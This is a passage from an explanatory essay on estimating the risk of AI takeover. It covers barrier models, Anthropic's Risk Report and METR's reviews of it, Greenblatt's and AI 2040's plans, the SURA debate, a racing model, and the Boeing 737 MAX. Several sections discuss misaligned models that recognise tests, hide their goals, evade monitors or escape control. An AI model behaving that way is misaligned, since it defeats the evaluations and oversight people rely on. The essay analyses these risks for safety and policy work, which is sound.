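But errors in these inputs probably won't cancel. Someone who is too optimistic about monitoring may well be too optimistic about containment, and the same barriers appear under several threats. Limits on computing power appear three times, and a single run of the simulation can treat them as strong against one threat and weak against another. The total is 4.3% with every input at its low value and 30% with every input at its high value. Even the preprint's own sensitivity test, which moves only the six starting probabilities together, gives a range of 8.2% to 17.9%, far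 wider than the 90% interval.

The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently within each run. If the failures of the barriers against each threat overlapped as much as possible, all of them would fail together as often as the most reliable one fails. With the central values, the total would then be 38% instead of 12.4%. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the total depends on the independence assumption, which the interval doesn't test. The preprint treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but also acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk.

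Another weakness is that many of the inputs are loosely inferred from other people's work. The starting probability for power-seeking, for example, comes partly from a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction. The failure rate for alignment techniques draws on published estimates of the overall risk from AI. The preprint then cites its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, but some agreement is expected because those estimates helped set the inputs.

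Losing control is also a broader outcome than an existential catastrophe. The right side of the diagram gives a 23% chance that, if people lose control, all three barriers against the worst consequence fail. That consequence covers human marginalisation, disempowerment and extinction. Multiplying 23% by the 12.8% chance of losing control puts its overall probability at 2.9%. The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people lose control, and concludes that emergency measures would prevent most of the harm. This seems to be a mistake, because the formula already multiplies the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by 12.8% gives about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six overlapping consequences.

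### When one layer carries most of the weight

Overall risk can be low because of several good safeguards or a single very strong one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a layered argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

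The middle claim rests on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent they are. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could mislead Anthropic in more than one way. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

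Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

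If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe, its more capable successors may not be safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that such a model is severely misaligned, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. The other two figures would probably rise as well, because a more capable model would be better at recognising tests and evading monitors. If they rose to 40% and 75%, the risk would be 15%.

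Limited capabilities are also the safeguard that AI companies are working hardest to remove. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. If AI is speeding up AI research, limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for long.

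## Estimating technical risk under different political and competitive conditions

How likely a safeguard is to fail depends partly on how long people have to build it, and on whether anyone in authority insists that they use it. An estimator can allow for this by describing several versions of the future, from close international cooperation to an all-out race, and weighting the chance of an AI takeover in each by how likely that version is:

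P(takeover) = P(S₁) × P(takeover | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(takeover | S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the versions, which together cover every possibility and don't overlap. The calculation includes all three kinds of failure. Governance and competition mostly affect how likely each version is, and technical difficulty mostly affects the risk within it.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an estimate of this kind in October 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by how much political will there is to prevent a takeover and how much time that will buys for safety work. Despite the title, there are five:

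- Plan A: Countries cooperate closely. Developers have about ten years for safety work, and AI capabilities grow slowly and under control.
- Plan B: The US government secures a lead of one to three years over rivals, and developers use it for safety work.
- Plan C: The leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. It aims to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is a bit rough.
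- Plan D: The company gives safety little support. A small team inside it has limited computing power, which it uses to get safety research out of the AI systems and prepare for a handover that is plausibly safe.
- Plan E: Almost nobody is working on the problem, so the priority is to create the political will to do so.

Greenblatt's probabilities for the five plans, and for a takeover under each, give a total of about 38%.

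| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk under the plan | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

Plans D and E have a combined probability of 60% but account for about 83% of the total risk. Plan A accounts for less than 1% because it is unlikely and fairly safe.

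Readers who disagree with the 38% can use the table to see which estimates affect it most. Raising the risk under a plan by ten percentage points adds a tenth of that plan's probability to the total, which is 4.5 points for Plan D and half a point for Plan A. Doubling the risk under Plan B, to 26%, adds only 1.3 points.

Moving probability from one plan to another changes total risk by the amount moved times the difference between the plans' risks. Moving ten percentage points from D to C lowers total risk by 10% × (45% − 20%), or 2.5 points. Moving ten from E to D lowers it by 3 points, and moving ten from D to A lowers it by 3.8.

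Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. That conclusion also depends on how hard each change is to achieve, which the table doesn't measure. Moving futures from Plan D to Plan A removes the most risk per point, but a treaty between rival powers is presumably much harder to achieve than a better-funded safety team.

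These calculations also assume that a future moved from Plan D to Plan C takes on Plan C's average risk. In futures that would have been Plan C anyway, the leading company may already want to be careful, whereas a company that uses its lead for safety work only because its employees embarrassed it into doing so might do the work badly. If risk in the moved futures fell only to 35%, moving ten percentage points of probability from D to C would reduce overall risk by 1 point instead of 2.5.

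### Rivals that don't slow down

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum*, objected that Plan B overlooks China. The US can't safely spend one to three years on safety work if Chinese developers use the same years to catch up. In a brief reply, Greenblatt mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies. The original post had also mentioned helping the US government keep its lead and stop the technology from spreading.

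Segerie then asked Claude to assess the exchange. Claude called the reply suggestive but incomplete, because a full answer would explain how the US could hold back a near-equal rival and how likely that was to work. Claude also raised the takeover risk under Plan B from 13% to about 27%, with a 90% interval of 15% to 45%. This is weak evidence, partly because Segerie had asked for a probability "more accurate than 13%", which implied that 13% was wrong.

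On its own, the new figure would add only 1.4 points to Greenblatt's total, but the same objection applies to other rows. Under Plan C, a rival could close a gap of two to nine months before the leading company finished its safety work. Under Plan D, managers worried about a competitor may give the safety team even less time and computing power. Suppose the risk is 27% under Plan B, 30% under Plan C and 50% under Plan D (the last two numbers are invented). The total is then 44.3%, about 6 points higher than before, and most of the increase comes from C and D.

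Plan A is less exposed because the rivals are part of the agreement. Plan E barely changes because hardly anyone was slowing down for safety anyway.

Another way to include the objection is to change the probabilities of the plans. If half of the futures that Greenblatt counts as Plan B would collapse into a Plan D race, 5 percentage points of probability move from a plan with a 13% risk to one with a 45% risk, which adds 1.6 points to the total risk. Raising the risk under Plan B as well could then count the same collapse twice.

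### The odds in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a longer treatment of similar plans. Six people wrote its scenario, including Greenblatt, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They recommend a Plan A in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, but they stress that they are not predicting it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

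Their Plan A tries to address the rival who doesn't slow down. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. He also reports the authors' view that China might accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes an agreement in which the US and China declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. After a year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Later, the US builds new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them if the agreement collapsed. The aim is for a country that breaks the agreement to lose the computing power it gained during the slowdown.

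Hamamoto also reports the odds that five of the authors assign to each plan, and Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The last column below shows the chance of a takeover, which is 100% minus Lifland's estimate. Lifland assumes that the US attempts each plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Probability: Greenblatt, 2025 | Probability: AI 2040 authors | Takeover risk: Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover risk: Lifland, 2026 |
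|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 5% | 3–15% | 7% | 28% |
| B: US lead, by sabotage in AI 2040 | 10% | 8–15% | 13% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation, no sabotage | not listed | 8–25% | not listed | 55% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 25% | 10–20% | 20% | 60% |
| D: race with little safety work | 45% | 25–50% | 45% | 75% |
| E: almost no safety work | 15% | not listed | 75% | not listed |

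Greenblatt's earlier probabilities fit the newer ranges fairly well, especially if his Plan C also includes the futures that AI 2040 calls C+. But Lifland's estimates of takeover risk are much higher. Combining them with Greenblatt's probabilities, and keeping Greenblatt's 75% risk for Plan E, gives a total risk of about 66%, compared with 38% using Greenblatt's own risk estimates. The main disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI would be under given political conditions, and much less about which conditions to expect.

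The comparison is rough because the two sets of plans aren't identical. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

Lifland's figures also suggest that extra time explains only part of the difference between plans. He expects the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over to last about 1 year under Plan D, 1.1 years under Plan C and 1.5 years under Plan C+. Moving from D to C adds about a month and cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, while moving from C to C+ adds about five months and cuts it by 5. His estimates must therefore depend heavily on how much of the available time and computing power a company spends on safety.

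### What sabotage does to the other risks

Greenblatt's reply to Segerie mentioned sabotage, and AI 2040 makes it the defining feature of Plan B. Under this plan, the US merges its main AI companies' work into one project under the president's ultimate control and sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead. Hamamoto explains that in the scenario the conflict escalates from cyberattacks to physical attacks, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war.

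The authors have "complicated feelings" about this plan. It might buy more time than Plan C, but it could start a war, and a government might carry out the sabotage without using the extra time for safety.

A table that includes only takeover risk leaves out other dangers, such as war. Suppose Greenblatt's Plan B carries a 15% chance of a catastrophic war, independent of its 13% takeover risk. The chance of at least one of the two is 1 − 0.87 × 0.85, or about 26%. Plan B has a lower takeover risk than his Plan C, but including the war risk would make it look more dangerous overall, unless Plan C also carries a similar omitted risk.

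Concentration of power is another such harm. Segerie puts roughly 40% on a gradual loss of human influence or an extreme concentration of power, and about 10% on a direct takeover by scheming AI after safeguards. Anyone with those views would learn little about their overall p(doom) from a table of takeover risks. Under Plan A, Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and a 42% chance of a "great future", which implies at least a 30% chance of avoiding such a takeover without reaching a great future.

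Kokotajlo now favours a different answer to the rival problem. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast recorded in late July 2026, he says the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If he is right, Segerie's objection is weaker for C+ than it looks. Much depends on how long Chinese developers would keep advancing without new American work to build on. Lifland's small gap between C and C+ suggests that he doesn't expect domestic regulation to help much.

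### A 15% risk under the best plan

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5% to 20%. Hamamoto's range for Plan A is 3% to 15%, which may be lower because "or something like it" covers more outcomes. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens.

Multiplying these two estimates gives a 0.75% to 3% chance that the world adopts Plan A and still suffers a catastrophe. This is only part of the overall risk, because it leaves out the 80% to 95% of futures in which nothing like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to escape human control under current race conditions.

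The risk under Plan A stays so high partly because a misaligned AI might hide its goals, so a ten-year pause doesn't guarantee ten years of useful feedback. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in a decade by themselves. He is more hopeful if they can first build honest AI researchers that work at about human level but much faster.

A commenter on the announcement doubted that the plan would hold AI back for so long, because researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then be much less useful. Another reader replied that Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The commenter still wanted legal limits on sharing new ideas, whereas Plan A requires nearly all AI research to be public so that outsiders can spot dangerous work.

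The risk under Plan A has little effect on Greenblatt's total. Replacing his 7% with Lifland's 28% adds about 1 point, because Plan A has only a 5% probability. But that risk matters a lot to anyone deciding which agreement governments should try to reach. AI 2040 also describes a Plan S, an indefinite halt to more capable AI. In a reply to the same commenter, the AI Futures Project said this "might even be better than Plan A". A government might accept Plan A if it thought the risk was 7%, but prefer Plan S if it thought the risk was 28%.

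### When one plan gets in the way of another

So far, each plan's probability and risk have been separate inputs. In practice, a campaign to make one plan more likely can also change how dangerous the others are.

Alexander made this argument in an October 2026 post, *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop developing AI even if their rivals continue, employees who share those concerns should quit, and countries that share them should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others.

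Alexander uses the letters differently from Greenblatt. Alexander's "Plan A" is any plan for a global pause, and his "Plan C" is everything else. He supports trying for a pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance of success lies in Plan C. Plan C depends on companies that take alignment seriously being at the front of the race. If those companies stop and the most concerned employees leave, the world may be worse off when the attempt at a pause fails.

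On the figures in Greenblatt's table, the campaign is worthwhile only if that damage is small. Plan A has a 5% probability and a 7% takeover risk, and the average risk under the other plans is about 40%. Suppose a campaign raises the probability of Plan A to 8%, taking the extra points proportionally from the others. This lowers the total takeover risk by about 1 percentage point. But the other plans still have a combined probability of 92%, so the benefit disappears if the campaign also raises their average risk from 40% to a little over 41%.

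By the same arithmetic, the campaign looks much better if it lowers the risk under the other plans, even slightly. Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may well fail, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help on balance even if a pause fails, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear. He also notes that many actions help both plans, though not equally.

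How a unilateral pause affects risk depends largely on what those who pause do next. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for a conditional pause, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. This limits the damage if a wider pause fails, because the company keeps its staff and loses only part of its lead. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

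In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises Alexander's Plan C in four steps: companies that take alignment seriously race ahead of the others, agree a pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, use the time to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this is functionally the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race, since both depend on the "good guys" building powerful AI first.

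*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause.

The estimate should include the chance that a company plans to stop racing but doesn't. Greenblatt's risks, used as a rough guide, put the chance of takeover at 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. If a company sets out to follow Plan C but has a 50% chance of never stopping and ending up in Plan D, its takeover risk is 32.5%. An estimator who gives it 20% is assuming that the company will stop as intended. Buterin's objection also raises the possibility that racing to gain a lead pushes rivals to go faster, which would increase the risk even for companies that do stop.

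### Estimates that assume no effort

Plan E resembles the condition behind another common estimate, the chance of catastrophe if nobody does anything to prevent it. The discussion under Paul Christiano's 2023 list of estimates shows that this condition is hard to define.

A reader proposed splitting p(doom) into two factors. The first is the chance of catastrophe if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and the second is the chance that governments and society fail to respond well enough. The reader put the first at 95% or more, reasoning that building powerful AI is somewhat easier than aligning it. The reader found the second much harder to estimate and was reluctant to give a firm number.

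Christiano's estimate was much lower. He put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. He thought companies might solve the problem anyway because they want a product that works and some of their staff and leaders are worried. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover was more like 80% to 90%.

Part of the gap exists because the two people assumed different conditions. Christiano imagined a world in which nobody tries. The reader explained that the 95% was for a world in which people do try, but their efforts are insufficient for the actual danger.

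An invented example shows how one person could hold both views. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary product testing is enough to make AI safe, and a 50% chance that only a strict international agreement would be enough. If nobody makes a special effort, the risk of takeover is 50%. But if we learn that efforts were insufficient, we can rule out the easy case, and the risk is close to 100%. This figure is high almost entirely because it assumes that efforts were insufficient. To get an overall risk from it, we still have to estimate how likely efforts are to be sufficient, which depends on how hard the technical problem is.

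The reader recognised this dependence. If a small team could secretly build a superintelligence with a few chips, preventing it would take drastic laws, but milder rules might be enough if the technology stayed expensive and easy to monitor. Part of the disagreement was also about substance rather than definitions. Christiano hadn't seen convincing arguments that takeover is the strong default, but he said that someone confident of this could reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

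"No effort" is also hard to define. Christiano found it difficult to separate government policy from companies' voluntary measures. If a company stops its model from lying because customers complain, that is commercial product work, but it may also reduce the risk of takeover. He imagined a world where police forces and armies could still buy AI and use it to enforce existing laws and win wars, but legislatures wouldn't pass many new laws against AI. Someone who assumed that companies would ignore even obvious faults would be estimating the risk in a much stranger world.

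Greenblatt's 75% for Plan E falls between Christiano's estimates of 50% and 80% to 90%. This order doesn't show who is more pessimistic, because Plan E allows for a little safety work, while Christiano's higher range is for a case where nobody ever does any. To compare such figures, an estimator would need to specify what companies still do for commercial reasons, which laws remain in force, and how many years safety work is neglected.

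## How technical, governance and competitive failures cause one another

Greenblatt's table takes political conditions as given and estimates how risky AI would be under each set, but technical problems can also change those conditions. A race leaves engineers less time to make a system safe, and if nobody can tell whether the system is safe, governments find it harder to write rules that would slow the race. A catastrophe that began with one kind of failure would probably come to involve the others.

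### How rivalry weakens technical safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to create the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

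A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. If µ is large, capability decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners, but if µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by taking more risk.

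Suppose n teams have the same safety level s, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth e × s to the team, so it gains d × es/µ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in those cases it now faces an extra probability d of disaster, which costs it d/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

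s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, they choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both chose full safety. Neither team can reach that 50% by changing only its own choice, because a team that chose full safety while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only 12.5% of the time.

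These choices depend on what teams know about each other's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be safer and weak ones take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

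Setting µ = 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk throughout this table. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks.

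Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when capability matters much more and each team knows only its own. A weak team may then gamble, but it will rarely beat four others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model is far too simple for its percentages to be used as forecasts. In the model, teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, there is no regulator, and safety work never improves the product. Real customers dislike AI that misbehaves, so some safety work helps a company compete. Still, the model suggests that the same engineers with the same tools may accept more risk when they have more rivals, or closer ones.

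Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, build trust or agree to be safer than they otherwise would be in a race. An agreement helps only if each team can check that the others are keeping to it, and checking is partly a technical problem.

### Why rules are hard to write when safety is hard to measure

A speed limit works because police can measure speed. A law that allowed companies to release only safe AI models would likewise need a way to measure safety, and nobody has one that is reliable for the most serious dangers.

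Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. They write the gap as the first quantity minus the second, but admit that neither has an agreed measure, so a regulator couldn't set a legal limit on it. Even evidence that the gap was widening wouldn't prove that control had become inadequate, because existing safeguards might still have margin to spare.

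An unreliable test is a poor basis for a rule. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and the best test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It flags about 12 models, of which only 3 are dangerous, so a company whose model fails can fairly argue that the model is probably safe. Of the 88 or so that pass, 2 are dangerous. Passing is therefore useful evidence of safety but not a guarantee, since it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 2.3%.

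Regulators can instead require things they can check, such as a published safety policy or completed tests, but a company can meet these requirements and still release a dangerous model. Treaties have the same problem. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, as the AI 2040 plan would require, but they can't yet inspect a model's goals in the same way. The problem may get worse. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) warns that safety will become harder to evaluate as AI becomes more capable.

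How much this weakens governance depends on who bears the burden of proof. Uncertainty favours release if a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, and delay if the company must show that the model is safe. Aviation puts the burden on the manufacturer, which needs official certification for a new airliner. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken even that system.

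### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how the plane was approved. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

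In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, which promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was considering a completely new aircraft, and the head of its airliner business told staff in January 2011 that he didn't expect to put new engines on the existing 737. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

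The new engines were larger and sat differently on the plane, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover.

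Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the new system, MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for MAX pilots. Across all of Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and, hours later, won the FAA's approval to remove it from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful.

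The FAA also authorized Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. At least four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

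The committee concluded that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure". Calling them a technical failure describes the last few minutes of each flight well, and might lead to a recommendation to use both sensors, but it doesn't explain why the weakness survived years of review. Calling them a governance failure explains the poor oversight but not why Boeing withheld information that the FAA needed. Calling them a competitive failure provides a motive, but rivalry with Airbus didn't force Boeing to rely on one sensor, and a stricter regulator might have rejected the design. All three labels also omit the role of the airline, Lion Air, whose mechanic had fitted the refurbished sensor that gave the false readings on the first plane to crash.

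Pressure to save time and money affected the design and weakened the checks that should have caught the flaw, so this was partly a common-cause failure.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. If they were right, part of the governance failure was in the rules themselves, and stricter enforcement would not have been enough.

### When accidents lead to action

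A visible accident can lower later risk by making regulators act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, following similar decisions by China, the EU and Canada. The plane was still grounded 18 months later, and more safety problems had come to light by then.

But airlines had kept flying the MAX for more than four months after the first crash, which killed 189 people. The day before that crash, MCAS had malfunctioned on the same plane, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to switch it off. The captain reported some of the problems but not how the crew had solved them, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

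Regulators may also fix the immediate fault and leave its causes in place. In January 2013, regulators grounded another new Boeing airliner, the 787, after two battery fires. US accident investigators later found inadequate FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions by Boeing. The committee found many of the same weaknesses in the MAX, which Boeing was already developing when the 787 was grounded.

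An estimator can treat a warning accident as a condition, like a race, by estimating the risk with and without the accident and weighting each estimate by the probability of that case. Using only the lower estimate would assume that the accident is certain to happen.

A serious AI accident may cause people to reduce the danger, but it is also evidence that the danger was greater than they thought. After such an accident, a forecaster could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk while believing that the response would help.

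### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 737 MAX is a useful example because it went wrong, but for the same reason it is poor evidence of how often rivalry leads to disaster. The committee noted that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades. Boeing and Airbus competed throughout that time, so safety can improve under competition when regulation is strong. AI has no certification system with comparable experience.

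The technical problems also differ. Engineers can reveal MCAS's dangerous behaviour by giving it a false sensor reading. An AI model that recognises a test might behave well until after its release, so regulators could miss the danger even if its developers share everything they know.

The FAA could also ground every MAX in the United States. Governments have some similar power over AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare later recounted. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the episode a "White House shutdown". But nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded copies.

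The biggest difference is that nobody could investigate or respond after an existential catastrophe, whereas two crashes produced evidence that investigators could study and regulators could act on.

### Company decisions in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a "voluntary framework", sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

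This is direct evidence that rivalry affects safety policy, because the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous. The argument may be right for a single company, but if every company accepts it, nobody stops, and like the teams in the racing model, they end up taking risks that they would all prefer to avoid.

Companies sometimes hold back models over safety concerns. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. This suggests that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns, though the delay was fairly short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

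Anthropic provided another counterexample at the end of November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

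The racing model predicts little caution when companies are so close together and know a lot about one another's progress. Perhaps enmity is lower than it looks, or safety work has commercial benefits that the model leaves out. Better security, for instance, also protects a company's lead from thieves. But a voluntary delay reassures rivals less than a binding commitment, because the company can end it at any time.

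In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The essay, which announced the training delay, also calls for legal guardrails, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

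Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks it relies too much on slowing down within the US. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, while Amodei puts the US lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If both are right, domestic rules can't provide enough time without an international agreement.

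AI companies can face legal trouble even for trying to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives could create a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The same month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

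Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete, but if companies fear that it also covers safety agreements, it could help keep a dangerous race going. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Exemptions also carry a risk, because companies could use a safety agreement as cover for keeping prices high or smaller rivals out. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawsuit only makes allegations, so it is better evidence of legal uncertainty than of a legal barrier.

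### Slow pathways with no single failure

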